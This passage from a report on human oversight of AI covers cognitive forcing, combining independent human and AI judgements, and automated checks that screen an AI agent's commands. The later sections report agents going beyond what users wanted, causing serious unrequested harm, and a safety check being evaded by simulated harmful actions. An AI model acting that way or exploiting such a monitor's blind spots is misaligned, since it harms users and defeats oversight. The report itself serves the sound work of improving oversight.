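Some reviewers understand the problem but can't act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, adds that people with the power to override a system may hesitate because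 they fear the consequences if the system is right. It concludes that knowing a system's limits is not enough, and that the system itself should have safeguards against operating beyond them.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Organisations can also use *cognitive forcing*, which requires a reviewer to make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The reviewer then has something to compare the answer with and has looked at the case at least once.

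In a pilot for Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants who were asked whether a claim was true often concentrated on the source documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanations. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI, so they changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. They made this change after only three sessions and didn't compare the two questions in the main experiment. Still, a supervisor who has to decide whether a claim is true may read the evidence more carefully than one who has to decide whether to accept an AI's answer.

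People who judge first can also become too attached to their own answers. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people usually kept their first answer when the AI contradicted it, even if the AI was right. The two disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People therefore ended up with the right answer in about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, whereas always siding with the AI would have given them 21.

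This suggests that judging first suits tasks where following a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. It doesn't show that judging first caused the stubbornness, because the analysis didn't compare judging first with seeing the advice first.

### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the human and AI judgements separate throughout, so nobody has to work out how far to trust the AI's advice. One person and the AI each judge the case. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

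The researchers simulated this procedure using judgements that people had made without AI help. Across the ten datasets, it was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain was 8 points for the people who were weakest at the task on their own and 1.9 points for the strongest. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from the extra human work.

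The procedure has an important drawback for supervision. It was 11.9 points less accurate than giving one person advice when the AI was wrong, though 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, partly because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The procedure was still more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures, its advantage disappears if accepting a wrong AI answer is about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is often true in medicine.

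The procedure also requires people who can do the task unaided. In 16 conditions, Berger and colleagues compared it with AI advice that came with an explanation. The procedure did better in 11 and worse in three. All three involved judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which unaided people did little better than chance.

The AI Act already requires a second reviewer in one case, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where the requirement is deemed disproportionate. But both people may see the AI's match before they judge it, so they could share the same automation bias. Asking each of them to compare the faces without knowing the AI's result would be closer to what Berger and colleagues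 tested.

Users would find it harder to judge an agent's actions independently, because they would have to do much of the agent's work themselves to have something to compare those actions with. They could instead decide beforehand which files or accounts a task should affect, then compare the agent's plan with that list. This would take less time than judging every command, but researchers would need to test whether it helps people catch more errors.

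### AI help with checking

Another AI system can do part of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, while testers refused 13.6%. The check caught 800 commands that testers approved, and testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. Testers did worse on the commands the check missed, refusing about 5% of them compared with 15% of those it caught.

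The automated check may be less reliable on real mistakes than on these planted commands, of which it missed 11%. In earlier tests at Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, so the difference may be due to chance. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic describes switching from careful manual review to the check as arguably a step backwards, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

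Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This fits the experiment, but the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work, and the comparison leaves out sessions that weren't flagged.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The user is the best person to say whether they agreed to an action, and can often do so without much technical skill if the prompt explains what the action would do. An organisation could therefore have the check pass doubtful cases to the user.

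This is a simple form of *scalable oversight*, which means helping people judge AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the check catches 83% of harmful actions while flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. It would flag about five actions in every 1,000, and about one in six of those would be harmful. A warning that raised a reviewer's H and F as before would now add only about three false alarms per extra catch. The flagged actions would be harder to judge than average, because even the harmless ones looked dangerous enough to be flagged, but a reviewer who now spends five seconds on each of 200 prompts could spend the same 17 minutes on a single flagged one.

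By contrast, only about one in 6,000 of the actions that the check did not flag would be harmful, so the same warning would cause about 4,000 false alarms for each additional harmful action caught. Users would have good reason to stop reviewing unflagged actions, and they might also take a missing flag as proof that an action was safe, as some readers do with untagged headlines. If the check consistently missed one kind of harmful action, probably nobody would notice during ordinary work.

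Developers can look for blind spots more efficiently by testing the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of simulated harmful actions that had got past the check, and Anthropic used them to improve it. Across those actions and a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the share that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. These rates don't apply to normal use because the actions were simulated. But an improvement to the check reaches every user at once and doesn't wear off after 50 prompts.
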